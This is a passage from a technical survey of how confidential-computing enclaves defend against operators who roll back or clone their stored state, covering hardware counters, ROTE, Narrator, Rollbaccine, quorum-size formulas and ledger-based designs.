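The operator could also delete every counter by reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the battery that powers the firmware settings. If the enclave's file identifies its counter, deletion alone does not produce a rollback, because the enclave will find the counter missing and stop. A program that instead creates a new counter and accepts whatever file it receives would be open to attack. After a reinstallation, the software had to contact an Intel server before the counter service would work again.

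These measurements are now mainly of historical interest. Briongos and colleagues wrote in 2026 that SGX is still available on server processors but that cloud enclaves have no hardware counters. Many published SGX designs assume a counter, so developers who deploy these designs today have to find a replacement for it.

### Who controls the counters that remain

Neither SEV-SNP nor TDX has included a persistent counter for the virtual machines it protects. The counter must come from another device or service, and the customer needs to know who controls it.

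Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024), in *CRISP*, compared the hardware options. Besides SGX and the TPM, they considered a replay-protected memory block, a small area of some flash storage devices that accepts only authenticated writes and counts them.

| Counter | Time to raise | Time to read | Increases before it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX service | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | 1.05 million |
| TPM | about 25 ms | about 15 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million |
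| Replay-protected flash | 19.97 ms | 3.8 ms | about 4.3 billion |

At full speed, a TPM counter would wear out within ten hours, while the flash counter would last about 2.7 years. The TPM figures come from earlier work and may not describe every current chip. Hartono and colleagues simulated the flash counter in their tests.

A TPM sits in the operator's machine, and the operator's software carries messages between the chip and the enclave. The enclave therefore has to authenticate the chip's replies and record which chip it first used. Without that record, the operator could connect a second TPM whose counter matched an old file.

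Cloud customers more often receive a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the chip for one virtual machine. Its counters are ordinary stored data. If the cloud company runs the program and keeps its data in a file, the company can restore that file together with an old copy of the customer's disk. The old counter then matches the old sealed state, so the check passes. Running the virtual TPM inside protected memory prevents the company from reading or editing its data. But if the virtual TPM relies on the company to store that data, it is as open to rollback as any other enclave.

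Control of replay-protected flash depends on who installs the device's key. The device shares this key with its user, and anyone who knows it can impersonate the device and report an old number. Hartono and colleagues assume a trustworthy set-up, either within enclaves or by the party that runs the protected application. Outsiders who also distrust that party would accept only a set-up within enclaves.

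### Raising the counter less often

A program can compensate for a slow counter by increasing it once for many saves. Hartono and colleagues built a system that acknowledges each save immediately and raises the counter shortly afterwards for the whole batch. Until the counter rises, the operator can roll back everything in that batch. They put this window at up to 40 milliseconds with the flash counter, or twice the time one increase takes. In a test that wrote to disk continuously, the average batch contained 206 saves and took 63 milliseconds to protect.

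The program can close this gap by waiting for the counter before it reveals a result. If the PIN enclave waits before it tells the user whether a guess was right, a rollback of the last batch discards only guesses whose answers nobody has received. The attacker gains no more than they would from an ordinary crash, apart from what the timing may reveal.

In the single-threaded disk test, waiting after just 1 per cent of saves cut the speed to 31 per cent of what it was without waiting. The slowdown was negligible in a certificate-signing service that wrote to disk less often, even when the system waited after 20 per cent of saves. An operator can also lengthen the exposure by delaying messages to the counter, so the system can stop the program when the counter takes too long to increase.

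Batching does not solve the crash problem. If the machine fails after the program saves a new version number but before the counter rises, the program will not restart from that state.

### Claiming the counter for one instance

As several of the applications described earlier showed, a counter alone does not stop a second copy from starting from the latest file. To prevent this, each instance must change the counter when it starts, so that no other instance can use the same file.

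Gregor and colleagues apply this rule in PALÆMON, a service that gives keys to attested programs and records a hash of each program's latest files. In one of its first uses, a company that licensed machine-learning software wanted to limit how many models a client could produce with it. The client could evade the limit by restoring the files from before a run. PALÆMON detects the old files by their hash, but only if the operator cannot fork PALÆMON itself and keep an outdated hash in a second copy.

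PALÆMON stores a version number *v* in its encrypted database and compares it with a hardware counter *c*. Suppose both stand at 7.

1. At start-up, PALÆMON checks that *v* = *c* and exits if they differ.
2. It raises *c* to 8 before it accepts any request.
3. It checks that *c* = *v* + 1. If *c* is higher, another copy has raised the counter too, and PALÆMON exits.
4. While it runs, it updates its database as often as it likes but leaves *v* at 7.
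5. At a normal shutdown, it stops accepting requests, finishes those in progress and sets *v* to 8.

If the operator starts a second copy after step 2, that copy finds *v* at 7 and *c* at 8 and exits. If two copies start together and both pass the first check, the first to raise the counter gets 8 and the other gets 9, so at most one continues. At shutdown, PALÆMON stops serving requests before it makes its database usable by a new instance.

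PALÆMON raises the hardware counter once per run instead of once per save, and Gregor and colleagues report a throughput five orders of magnitude above that of SGX's own counters. However, PALÆMON cannot distinguish a crash from an attack. After a power failure, the counter *c* is 8 but *v* is still 7, so PALÆMON will not restart. An operator can also cause a lockout by starting two copies together, because the losing copy raises the counter to 9 while the surviving copy sets *v* to only 8 when it shuts down.

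Gregor and colleagues accept this risk because they expect machines to be well maintained and have backup power, and because they would switch to another PALÆMON instance after an unplanned outage anyway. For the programs that PALÆMON serves, they offer a strict mode. In this mode, if a program stops without reporting its final file hash, as in a crash, it can restart only after a board of stakeholders approves a new expected hash.

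Proof of Luck, a blockchain design reviewed by Briongos and colleagues, uses the cruder method of taking every counter on the machine when it starts. This leaves none for a second copy or for any other program.

PALÆMON's rule would work with any counter that the operator cannot reset. Since SGX servers in the cloud no longer provide one, a new deployment would need to keep the counter on a separate device or in a group of enclaves on other machines.

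## Can enclaves keep counters for one another?

Enclaves on several machines can replace a hardware counter. Each one keeps the others' counters in its protected memory, and an enclave that restarts retrieves its latest counter value from the rest. This works as long as enough of them stay running. It also depends on who sets up the group, because an operator who can create a second group may be able to fork the applications that rely on the first.

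### How ROTE raises and checks a counter

ROTE, the 2017 design by Matetic and colleagues, runs a counter enclave on every machine in the group. Applications on the same machine call it through a library, so their developers do not have to deal with the other machines. The counter enclave keeps a table with one counter for each local application. It also has its own counter, which it increments whenever the table changes. The other machines store only this number.

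A trusted administrator sets up the group. The administrator has to make sure that only one set of counter enclaves exists and that its members hold one another's genuine keys.

Suppose the PIN enclave is the only application on machine A and has recorded six guesses, so its counter and the counter enclave's own counter both stand at 6. When a seventh guess arrives, the update that Matetic and colleagues describe runs as follows:

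1. The PIN enclave asks A's counter enclave for an increase. The counter enclave raises both numbers to 7.
2. It signs its own new number and sends it to the other counter enclaves.
3. Each of them writes the number into its table and returns an echo, a message that repeats the number.
4. Once enough echoes have arrived, A's counter enclave sends each one back to the member it came from.
5. Each member checks the returned echo and, if it is still valid, sends a final confirmation.
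6. After enough confirmations, A's counter enclave seals its table and tells the PIN enclave to go ahead. The PIN enclave seals its new state with the number 7 and answers the user.

ROTE increments the counter before the PIN enclave has saved the matching file, so it has the same crash problem as a hardware counter. Niu, Peng and colleagues (2022), who present a later design of the same kind in *Narrator*, point out that an application may be unable to recover its state after a crash.

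When the PIN enclave restarts, it loads the file the operator supplies and requests the current number from A's counter enclave. The counter enclave first checks with the group that its own counter is up to date, because it too might be an outdated copy. The PIN enclave accepts the file only if the number inside matches the reply.

A counter enclave loses its table when it restarts. It agrees on new session keys with the other members, loads its own sealed file and requests the number each member holds for it. If the highest number returned is above the one in the file, the file is old and the counter enclave rejects it. The other members also send the numbers they hold for the rest of the group, so the restarted enclave can resume keeping counters for them.

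### Why each update takes two rounds

An echo proves that a member recorded the new number, but the member may have restarted since. Niu and colleagues explain that ROTE and Narrator need a second round because an operator could otherwise use the recovery procedure to roll a counter back.

Take five counter enclaves, A to E, with a quorum of three that includes A itself, and suppose that echoes alone were enough. A has just raised its counter from 6 to 7. The operator, who decides when messages arrive, could then do the following:

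1. It delivers A's message only to B. B records 7 and sends an echo. The operator restarts B, which asks C, D and E for A's number, hears 6 from all three and records 6.
2. It delivers A's message to C, which also records 7 and sends an echo. The operator restarts C, which hears 6 from B, D and E.
3. A now has echoes from B and C. With its own record, that makes three, so A lets the PIN enclave answer the user.
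4. The operator restarts A and the PIN enclave with their version 6 files. B, C and D all report 6, so both files pass the check.

The attacker has gained an extra guess, although only one counter enclave was ever down at a time.

The confirmation round stops this attack. When A returns B's echo, B finds 7 in the echo but 6 in its table, so it does not confirm. A member can confirm only if it still has the number after A has collected all the echoes, so at that moment A and the members that go on to confirm all hold 7. If the operator then restarts one of them, the restarted member has to consult three of the other four, and at least one will report 7.

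### How large the group has to be

Matetic and colleagues allow for up to *f* compromised members, whose processors an attacker has broken, and up to *u* members that are unreachable or restarting. A compromised member can report any number it likes. The group has *n* members and needs a quorum of *q* for every update and every read, which leads to two conditions:

- The group must be able to reach a quorum when *u* members are missing, so *q* ≤ *n* − *u*.
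- Any two quorums share at least 2*q* − *n* members. At least one of these must be honest, so 2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1.

Setting *q* to its largest permitted value, *n* − *u*, turns the second condition into *n* − 2*u* ≥ *f* + 1. The smallest possible group therefore has

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1 members and a quorum of *q* = *f* + *u* + 1.

With *f* = 1 and *u* = 1, the group has four members and a quorum of three. Suppose D is compromised. While A is unreachable, B, C and D acknowledge an increase of the counter from 6 to 7. Later, C is down and an application restarts, so it has to get its number from A, B and D. A still has 6 and D falsely reports 6, but B reports 7, and the application uses the highest number. If D reports 9 instead, the application rejects its genuine file and stops, which interrupts the service but does not roll it back.

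A group of three with a quorum of two would fail here, because C and D could acknowledge the increase and A and D could then both report 6. If no member is compromised, *f* is zero and the formula gives the ordinary majority group of 2*u* + 1 members.

The formula protects the counter's value, but a hostile member can still stop the service. If D does not answer while C is restarting, only two of the four members respond and no update can finish.

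On a local network, ROTE added only 1 to 2 milliseconds to each update, far less than the hardware counters take. In simulations of local groups with up to 20 members, the delay stayed at around 3 milliseconds or less. For groups of up to six members at distant sites, the delay was between about 0.2 and 1.4 seconds. A group is therefore faster when all its members are in one data centre, but a single power failure or operator can then stop them all.

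### When one operator owns every machine

Matetic and colleagues state that, under ROTE, an attacker can violate integrity only by resetting all participating platforms to their initial state. This is hard for an intruder who controls only some of the machines, but an operator who owns all of them can wipe and restart the whole group with ordinary administrative tools.

Switching everything off is not enough for a rollback, because the restarted counter enclaves find no running member with the latest numbers and the group cannot resume. The operator also needs a new group whose counters start at zero. The operator could then run the PIN enclave without a saved file, let it save its state until the new counter reaches 6, and restart it with the version 6 file from the old group. The file opens because the code and the machine are the same, and its number matches the new counter. The check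 would catch this only if the file also recorded which group had issued the number. The migration attack on hardware counters described earlier works in much the same way.

Only the administrator prevents the operator from creating a new group. If the administrator works for the operator, users who distrust the operator have no reason to trust the counters. Tolerating *f* compromised processors adds little protection in this case, since an operator who can break one processor can probably break the others the same way.

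Niu and colleagues also report a flaw in ROTE's restart procedure that lets an adversary run two groups at once and thereby roll back or fork applications. If they are right, the original protocol does not provide the guarantee that Matetic and colleagues claim, even with an honest administrator.

Narrator keeps ROTE's approach to restarts but adds a check. In both designs, the current session key identifies the one valid counter enclave on each machine. If the operator starts C′, a clone of counter enclave C, the clone must hear from three of the other four members before it can work. Those three then use the clone's new keys, so C is left in contact with at most one member, too few for a quorum.

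The original C keeps running, however, and the operator could try to assemble a second group from discarded copies like it. Before a Narrator member agrees on new keys with a restarted enclave, the member therefore checks that it still belongs to the group itself. In a group of five, it must get answers from two other members under its current keys. A discarded copy cannot get these answers, so it cannot admit a restarted enclave.

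### Using a blockchain to fix the first membership

Narrator replaces ROTE's administrator with a blockchain, a public record that many parties maintain jointly and that none of them can rewrite alone. An application could record every change of state there and do without counter enclaves. But Niu and colleagues note that a Bitcoin transaction can take up to an hour to confirm and cost $1.60 on average at the time. Narrator therefore uses the blockchain only once, to set up the group:

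1. One counter enclave acts as leader. It exchanges attestations with the others, collects their public keys and sends everyone the full list.
2. Each counter enclave hashes its sealing key to produce an identifier. A clone on the same machine has the same sealing key and therefore the same identifier.
3. Each one looks up its identifier on the blockchain and stops if it finds a record there.
4. If it finds none, it writes a record with its identifier and a hash of the key list. It starts work only after it receives proof that the blockchain has accepted the record.

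The operator carries these messages and could hide an existing record in step 3 by supplying an old copy of the blockchain. The attack would still fail at step 4, because the blockchain rejects a second enclave's record under the same identifier and the operator cannot forge the proof of acceptance. The proof consists of signatures from the committee that runs the blockchain. Niu and colleagues chose this type of blockchain because its accepted records are final as long as less than a third of the committee is dishonest, whereas Bitcoin can occasionally reverse a recent transaction.

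If a counter enclave crashes in step 4 before the proof arrives, it can never join, because a restart looks the same as an attempt to clone it. Niu and colleagues accept this because set-up happens only once.

Briongos and Soriente object that the blockchain, though distributed, is still a trusted third party. They suggest instead running CloneBuster, their cache-based detector, during set-up, but they did not design it to withstand a malicious cloud provider.

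Narrator's record also guarantees less than an administrator's promise that only one group exists. It rules out a second counter enclave on the same machine, but an operator with ten machines could register two groups of five. This does not affect an SGX application that seals its files to one machine, because that machine belongs to only one group. But an application that gets its key from an outside service could run on machines in both groups and keep a different history in each, so its users would need to know which group's record to expect.

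The record also makes a complete power failure more serious. A restarted counter enclave needs answers from a majority of working members, and after such a failure no members are working. The same program cannot set up a new group on those machines either, because it would find the old records and stop. The operator can therefore destroy the service but cannot roll it back. Niu and colleagues do not count such a shutdown as an attack, because clients would easily notice it and no application could resume from old state. They advise providers to choose a group large enough for the failures they expect.

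### How Narrator handles thousands of updates a second

Narrator stores a hash of the application's state instead of a counter. Before the PIN enclave processes a guess, it saves its current state *S*, the incoming request *I* and any random numbers *r* that it will need. It then sends the group the value

*SD* = Hash(*S* ‖ *I* ‖ *r*).

The rest works as in Memoir, except that the group replaces the chip. The enclave processes the guess only after the group has recorded this value, and after a crash it repeats the same request. This avoids ROTE's crash problem but requires a deterministic program.

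The counter enclaves use a form of consistent broadcast, a protocol in which a sender gets a group to record the same message. The local counter enclave sends the hash to every member, collects echoes from a majority, announces that the value is final, and collects confirmations from a majority. Each application orders its own requests, so Narrator does not need a full consensus protocol, in which all members agree on a single order for everyone's requests. Niu and colleagues chose the simpler protocol to keep the trusted code small.

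They then made three changes to increase speed:

- An application saves each request as it arrives but its complete state only now and then. After a crash, it replays the requests since the last complete save.
- A counter enclave combines the waiting updates from several applications into one batch and records them together.
- The second round for one batch travels in the same messages as the first round for the next batch, so each batch needs one round trip on average.

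With five counter enclaves and batches of 60, Narrator completed 5,880 updates a second on a local network, and Niu and colleagues reported a delay of 3 to 8 milliseconds. With batches of ten, it completed 1,730 updates a second. When they set the round-trip time between members to 20 milliseconds, each update took 44 to 51 milliseconds, so they too recommend keeping the group in one data centre.

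Niu and colleagues measured ROTE at 4.32 milliseconds per update under the same local conditions, or 231 updates a second. This is slower than the 1 to 2 milliseconds that Matetic and colleagues reported, partly because the two rounds alone took more than 2 milliseconds on the simulated network. Niu and colleagues describe Narrator as 30 times faster than ROTE, although the ratio in their own figures is about 25.

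Most of that advantage comes from batching and overlapping the rounds. Without these changes, Narrator also processed 231 updates a second, and Niu and colleagues say batching could be added directly to ROTE. The tests ran on four desktop computers with simulated network delays. The team had not implemented the blockchain step, so the results do not show how long set-up takes or how a slow blockchain affects it.

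### Protecting applications without changing them

ROTE and Narrator require developers to add a library call at every important save. This is impractical for large existing programs such as PostgreSQL, a database with about 1.3 million lines of code. Many customers choose confidential virtual machines because these machines can run such programs unchanged.

Rollbaccine protects the virtual disk without changing the application. It relies on the fact that well-written programs already cope when an ordinary crash leaves the disk slightly out of date. If the disk always returns to a state that such a crash could have produced, the application needs no other protection against old storage.

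Rollbaccine runs inside the virtual machine's operating system, between the file system and the disk. The machine that runs the application is the primary, and one or more backup machines keep copies of its disk. All of them run in protected memory. For every write, the primary encrypts the data, keeps a hash of it in memory, numbers the write and sends it to the backups.

The primary waits for the backups only when a write must survive a crash. An application requests this by asking the operating system to flush the data to disk, and the resulting write carries a flag. The primary reports a flagged write as complete only after the backups confirm that they have received it and all earlier writes. It copies other writes in the background, since an ordinary disk may lose those in a crash too.

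While the primary is running, it checks everything it reads from disk against the hashes in its memory. After a restart those hashes are gone, and recovery proceeds as follows:

1. The customer, or a service acting for the customer, gives the restarted machine a new identity.
2. The machine registers a new membership list with CCF, a ledger that itself runs in a group of enclaves.
3. It tells the members of earlier lists to stop working under them, and waits for a reply from at least one member of each.
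4. It copies the hashes from the most up-to-date member, checks its whole disk against them and replaces any page that does not match.

One reply is enough in the default arrangement of one primary and one backup because each flushed write has reached both machines. The new identity prevents the operator from faking a crash and then running the old and new machines as equal members. But the primary answers reads without consulting the backups, so it appears that an operator could cut off an old primary and let it keep answering from outdated data until it next has to flush a write.

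The cost depends on how often an application flushes data. The tests in *Rollbaccine* used AMD's confidential virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud and compared each result with an unprotected local disk:

| Workload | Effect of Rollbaccine |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 15% lower throughput, 19% higher latency |
| Hadoop file system | at most 5% lower throughput |
| Simulated web server | little or no difference |
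| Simulated mail server | 71% lower throughput, latency 2.7 times as high |

The mail server flushed its data after every fourth operation, so it spent much of its time waiting for the backup. Microsoft's own replicated disks reduced PostgreSQL's throughput by 35 per cent and did not protect against rollback. A customer who already pays for replicated storage might therefore lose no speed by switching.

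Recovery is slow. With a 600-gigabyte disk, the restarted machine took about 11 seconds to fetch the hashes and 395 seconds to check the disk, on top of the time the cloud took to start it. The hashes occupied 2.4 gigabytes of memory. Rollbaccine can move most of them to disk, but it then runs more slowly.

Rollbaccine protects only the data that the application flushes. If the PIN program writes its guess count but does not flush it, the operator can crash the machine before the count reaches the disk. Rollbaccine would then correctly restore the disk to a state without that guess, giving the attacker another guess without any rollback. A program that keeps its data in a separate cloud storage service is not protected unless the provider also runs that service on Rollbaccine.

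An operator can also prevent recovery by restarting every machine. The enclaves then detect that they cannot establish the latest state and stop, so the customer may lose the data, but the application does not run on an old version. *Rollbaccine* relies on the customer being able to take action against a provider that does this.

*Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of the widely used ZFS file system that avoids copying the disk by summarising it in a few hundred bytes of hashes and related codes. Whenever an application flushes data, the file system registers the new summary with a separate group of enclaves, which run an adapted version of CCF. Registration takes 0.68 milliseconds, compared with the 2 milliseconds the paper cites for ROTE, although the two figures come from different tests.

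Most workloads ran less than 10 per cent slower than on ordinary ZFS, and one registry could serve 25 file systems with heavy write traffic. But the registry holds only the summaries. If the operator supplies an old disk, the file system detects the mismatch and refuses to start. The owner then has to restore a backup and may lose the most recent updates.

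## What if the enclaves that keep the record are restarted or copied too?

ROTE and Narrator store a number or a hash for other programs. Many services instead run a complete replication protocol inside enclaves, so the members store the data, vote on changes and elect a leader. Designers usually choose a crash-tolerant protocol such as Raft or Paxos. These protocols assume that a member either follows its program or stops, and they need 2*f* + 1 members to survive *f* failures. Byzantine-tolerant protocols also allow a faulty member to behave arbitrarily, for example by sending false messages, and they usually need 3*f* + 1 members.

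A replication protocol that tolerates only crashes is not enough for enclaves that reload their state from disk, because a member that loads an old file keeps running but has lost its record of what it sent the others. Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues, in *RR* (2023), accept that such a protocol is sufficient for enclaves that keep everything in memory, because these can only run the attested program or stop.

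### Why a member has to remember its vote

Raft divides time into numbered epochs, each with at most one leader. A member votes for one candidate per epoch and writes its vote to disk, and a candidate with votes from a majority becomes leader. The leader adds entries to a shared log, and an entry is committed once a majority has stored it.

Suppose C votes for A in epoch 8, and the operator then restarts C from a file sealed before the vote. C can now vote for D in the same epoch. A has votes from A, B and C, and D has votes from C, D and E, so both become leader. Raft identifies an entry by its epoch and log position, as *Chimera* explains, so the two leaders can create different entries with the same identifier. The operator can then get each half of the group to accept its own version, as in the five-member attack described earlier.

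Paxos has the same weakness. In the version that Dinis and colleagues adapt, each member records on disk the operation it has accepted for each position. A member that loses this record can accept a different operation for the same position.

### How many members two quorums have to share

One repair is to make the quorums larger. As shown earlier, a write to *W* members and a later read from *R* members share at least *W* + *R* − *n* of the group's *n* members. If the operator can roll back up to *r* members, all *r* might be among the shared ones. At least one more shared member must still have the latest value, so the group needs

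*W* + *R* − *n* ≥ *r* + 1.

For five members and one rollback, *W* = 4 and *R* = 3 are enough, since 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. Suppose A, B, C and D record the seventh guess of a PIN. The operator then rolls D back to six and cuts off A and B. A read from C, D and E still gets seven from C.

The cost is availability. A write now needs four members, so the service stops accepting guesses when two are down, although it can still read the count. The following table gives the options for a group of five:

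| Write quorum | Read quorum | Rollbacks tolerated | Members that can be down for a write | Members that can be down for a read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A group can continue both kinds of operation with *f* members down if each quorum is at most *n* − *f*. The condition then becomes *n* ≥ 2*f* + *r* + 1. The group needs six members to tolerate two absent members and one rollback, and seven to tolerate two of each, the same number as a Byzantine-tolerant protocol.

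No choice of quorum helps if the operator can roll back every member. Even if all *n* members take part in every write and every read, the write and read quorums share only *n* members, and the condition requires *n* + 1.

### Larger quorums only after a restart

Dinis and colleagues reduce the overhead by relying on an enclave's ability to detect that it has restarted, because it has just run its start-up code. Their restart-rollback fault model therefore allows a member to crash at any time and return with genuine but old state, and assumes that it otherwise follows its program. A restarted member marks its replies as suspicious until it has compared its state with that of enough other members.

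A reader counts the suspicious replies, *s*, and waits for more replies when there are any. If at most *r* members can be rolled back and at most *f* can be unreachable, the sizes are

*n* = max(*r*, *f*) + *f* + 1, *W* = max(*r*, *f*) + 1 and *R* = *f* + min(*s*, *r*) + 1.

For *r* = 1 and *f* = 2, this gives five members, and a majority of three is enough as long as no member has restarted. Suppose A, B and C record the seventh guess, and the operator then rolls back C and cuts off A and B. C, D and E all report six guesses, but C's reply is suspicious, so the reader needs a fourth reply. That reply can come only from A or B, which have both recorded seven, so the service waits until one of them answers.

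The limit *r* is an assumption that an administrator sets, and the protocol cannot check it. With *r* = 1, a reader never waits for more than four replies, so if an operator rolls back both B and C, all four can still be old. Dinis and colleagues advise setting *r* to at least the largest number of members that any one administrator controls, and they assume that administrators do not collude. In their example, three companies run ten members in four data centres. The company with the most members has four, so *r* is 4.

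They adapted Paxos and an older protocol called ABD, which stores a single value that clients can read and overwrite. Adapting Paxos took 24 changed and 28 new lines of code, while ABD took 72 changed and 211 new lines. ABD needed more work partly because read quorums can be small. With seven members, *r* = 4 and *f* = 2, a write needs five members but a read needs only three when no member has restarted, so two readers may contact entirely different members. During an unfinished write, one client could see the new value and a later client could see the old one. The adapted protocol therefore marks a value as stable once a full write quorum has it. If the newest value a reader finds is not marked stable, the reader waits for more replies and, if necessary, completes the write itself.

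Dinis and colleagues compared the protocols on SGX machines in a local network, with *f* and *r* both set to 2:

| Operation | Restart-rollback version | Byzantine-tolerant version |
|---|---|---|
| ABD read | about 200,000 a second | about 30,000 a second |
| ABD write | about 110,000 a second | about 2,000 a second |
| Paxos fast read | about 200,000 a second | about 160,000 a second |
| Paxos update | about 65,000 a second | about 20,000 a second |

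The new versions matched the performance of the ordinary crash-tolerant ones, which have no rollback protection. However, no member restarted during these tests, so the read quorums never grew. In separate tests, operations slowed as more members restarted, and reads became slower than in the crash-tolerant version when most of the group had just restarted.

### An acknowledgement can be out of date

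The quorum formula assumes that all *W* members hold the new value when the write finishes. Keshavarzi and colleagues found that the ABD version in *RR* does not ensure this and can return an old value. ROTE's confirmation round prevents this kind of fault. In their example, which has three members and quorums of two, a single restart is enough to cause it. C acknowledges a new value, restarts and recovers the old one from A and B, which have not yet received the new value. B then receives and acknowledges the new value, so the write counts as finished although only B holds it.

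Keshavarzi and colleagues consider ROTE's extra round safe but note that it has to reach the same quorum twice. If members keep failing, an update may never finish.

The TEE-Rex algorithm numbers each member's restarts. When C restarts for the second time, it sends the number 2 to the members it consults, and they attach it to their later acknowledgements. B's acknowledgement then shows that C has restarted twice, but C's earlier acknowledgement carries the number 1, so the service discards it and asks C again.

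The scheme fails if C uses a number twice, but C cannot keep its last number on its own disk. Earlier designs used a hardware counter. In TEE-Rex, C requests its last number from the other members, adds one, and has a write quorum record the new number before C uses it.

### What is possible and what is not

Keshavarzi and colleagues also proved how large a group must be to store a single value that clients read and overwrite. Let *k* be the number of members that fail for good, crash endlessly or roll back, and let *r* be the number of these that roll back. Let *b* be the number of sound members that restart at least once with their latest state intact. A design that always gives correct answers and always finishes exists if, and only if,

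*n* ≥ 2*k* + min(*b*, *r*) + 1.

The smaller of *b* and *r* appears because the designer can handle restarted members in two ways. The group can let them answer reads and include enough other members to outvote the rolled-back ones, which requires *r* extra members. Or it can bar every restarted member from answering reads, which requires *b* extra members because it also excludes sound ones.

A group with two faulty members needs six members in total if one of the two rolls back and at least one honest member restarts. It needs seven if both roll back and at least two honest members restart, which is as many as it needs to tolerate arbitrary misbehaviour. If no honest member ever restarts, five are enough, because the group can ignore any member that does. With fewer members than the formula requires, no design can guarantee that the group both stays correct and keeps answering. The algorithm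 that Keshavarzi and colleagues give for this case stays correct but may stop answering.

Their other result allows any number of rollbacks. If *d* members never stay up for good and *c* members crash at least once, a group needs *n* ≥ *d* + *c* + 1 members. TEE-Rex achieves this without using any disk. A group of five can tolerate one member that never returns and two others that restart and lose everything. The service also keeps working if more members restart over time, provided that the crashes are at least 12 times the maximum message delay apart.

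The limit on crash frequency affects only whether TEE-Rex keeps running. The algorithm never returns old data, however many members the operator restarts. If all of them restart at once, no member has valid memory and reads stop. Against a single operator who owns every machine, this is a stronger guarantee than quorum sizes can give, but it covers only rollback. The model treats each member as one process and doesn't include an operator who runs two copies of a member.

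### Letting only one copy vote

*Pallas and Aegis* (Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, 2026) includes cloned enclaves in its threat model. Pallas is a blockchain consensus protocol in which each member has a small trusted enclave and untrusted host software. Aegis is the component that keeps the members in the same voting round. Together they ensure that only one enclave per member can vote in any round.

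Rounds form sessions, and a new enclave can start voting only when a session begins. Suppose C is active and the operator starts a clone, C′:

1. C′ picks a random number, called a nonce, and keeps it only in memory. C has a different nonce, so the group can tell them apart.
2. C′ signs a request to join the next session that includes its nonce. The members vote on the request as they would on an ordinary transaction. If several copies of C apply for the same session, only the first request counts.
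3. At the end of the session, the members stop ordinary voting and sign a list of the newcomers and their nonces.
4. An enclave can enter the next session if its own nonce is on the list. It can also enter if it voted in the previous session and the list names no replacement for it.

If the list names C′, C loses its vote at the start of the session. Otherwise C keeps its vote and C′ cannot vote. An honest enclave that has crashed returns in the same way. An old sealed file does not help the operator, because it contains no valid nonce.

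The group waits until the end of a session to switch from C to C′ because its members may not all move to a new round at the same moment. If each member switched as soon as it saw the request, some might count C's vote and others the vote of C′ in the same round.

Pallas tolerates *f* hostile hosts and *u* crashed enclaves with 2*f* + 2*u* + 1 members. Tolerating one of each requires five members, one more than ROTE's formula gives. If more than *u* enclaves crash together, hostile hosts can block progress by staying silent. Decouchant and colleagues add a recovery procedure in which the members elect a new set of enclaves, but this procedure requires *u* to be at least *f*.

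Pallas stops a minority of hosts from exploiting clones, but it does not stop an operator who controls every host. In the published protocol, the untrusted host software compiles the list of newcomers, and the enclave checks the session number before it signs but does not check the list. A valid list needs *f* + *u* + 1 signatures, so at least one comes from a member with an honest host if the limit on hostile hosts holds. If one operator controls every host, nothing in this step prevents that operator from obtaining signatures on two different lists, one with C′ and one without.

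Decouchant and colleagues tested Pallas on Amazon's cloud. Without restarts, it performed about as well as Damysus, the protocol it is based on, which has no rollback protection. They also tested Damysus with ROTE and a Byzantine-sized version with 3*f* + 1 members. With empty transactions and members in four European regions, the ROTE version had 41 per cent lower throughput and 29 per cent higher latency than Pallas. The Byzantine-sized version had 33 per cent lower throughput and 25 per cent higher latency.

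Frequent restarts slow a large group much more than a small one. When three of seven members restarted in every session, throughput fell by up to 13 per cent and latency rose by up to 17 per cent. With 20 of 41 members restarting, throughput fell by 69 per cent and latency tripled. Neither test included a hostile host.

### Treating a restarted member as hostile or as new

A group can avoid special recovery rules by counting a restarted member as hostile and running with 3*f* + 1 members. The member can then return at once with whatever state it has. This also covers clones, because two copies of a member count as one hostile member that sends conflicting messages. But every honest restart from old state counts toward the *f* hostile members the group can tolerate, and the extra members slow down every operation. *Chimera* reports tests in which the larger group was about 10 per cent slower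 for small *f* and about 20 per cent slower for *f* = 20.

The alternative, used by the ledger system CCF, is to remove the restarted member and admit it as a new one, with a new identity and no memory of earlier votes. This adds no overhead to normal operation, and 2*f* + 1 members are enough. After a crash, however, the remaining members have to agree on the change, which takes two rounds of consensus in Raft, and the new member has to copy the entire state. According to *Chimera*, this takes several hours to days for a blockchain with hundreds of gigabytes of data. If a majority has crashed, too few members remain to approve a new one.

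*Chimera* treats a member's log and its votes differently. A restarted member can recover its log from the other members, which have copies. They may not have a record of how it voted, so it keeps its votes and current epoch on its own disk and protects them with a trusted counter. The votes and epoch change only when the leadership changes, so a slow counter adds little delay. The design needs a counter that the operator cannot reset, and it does not deal with clones.

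Signal's key-recovery service adds replacement servers as new members and also uses larger quorums. Connell, Fang and colleagues describe its third version, SVR3, in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*. Signal had already released part of SVR3 to millions of users. Its enclaves never seal their state, so there is no old file to restore, and a replacement server copies the data from the other members. The team was still concerned that an attacker with physical access could restore old pages of a running enclave's memory. In ordinary Raft, a leader rolled back in this way could reuse an old log position, and the other members would accept the new entry.

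SVR3's modified Raft links each entry to the previous ones by a hash, so members reject a replacement that does not fit their log. Any two quorums share more than *s* members, where *s* is the number of rolled-back members the group tolerates (Signal sets it to 2). A quorum must also promise never to delete an entry before it is committed. Connell and colleagues prove that these rules prevent two members from applying different entries at the same position, as long as the attacker rolls back no more than *s* machines. SVR3 is not designed to keep running during such an attack. If too many servers crash, the group's data is lost, and users whose phones still hold the secret have to create a new backup.

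## Can a ledger decide which history is the true one?

A ledger is a list that can grow but whose existing entries cannot change. If the PIN enclave has to record each guess in the next free position of a ledger, two copies of the enclave cannot both record a seventh guess, and the history in the ledger is the true one. But the operator often runs the ledger too and could try to fork it. Nimble prevents this by keeping the ledger's last entry in a group of small enclaves. The Confidential Consortium Framework, or CCF, runs the whole ledger inside enclaves, and other systems rely on a blockchain that independent parties maintain.

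### Endorsers that hold only the last entry

Cloud storage services already copy data, put writes in order and recover from failures, so Nimble, a system by Angel and colleagues, stores the full ledger in such a service and lets untrusted programs, called coordinators, handle requests. The trusted part is a set of endorsers, small enclaves that hold the latest entry of each ledger in memory and sign it on request.

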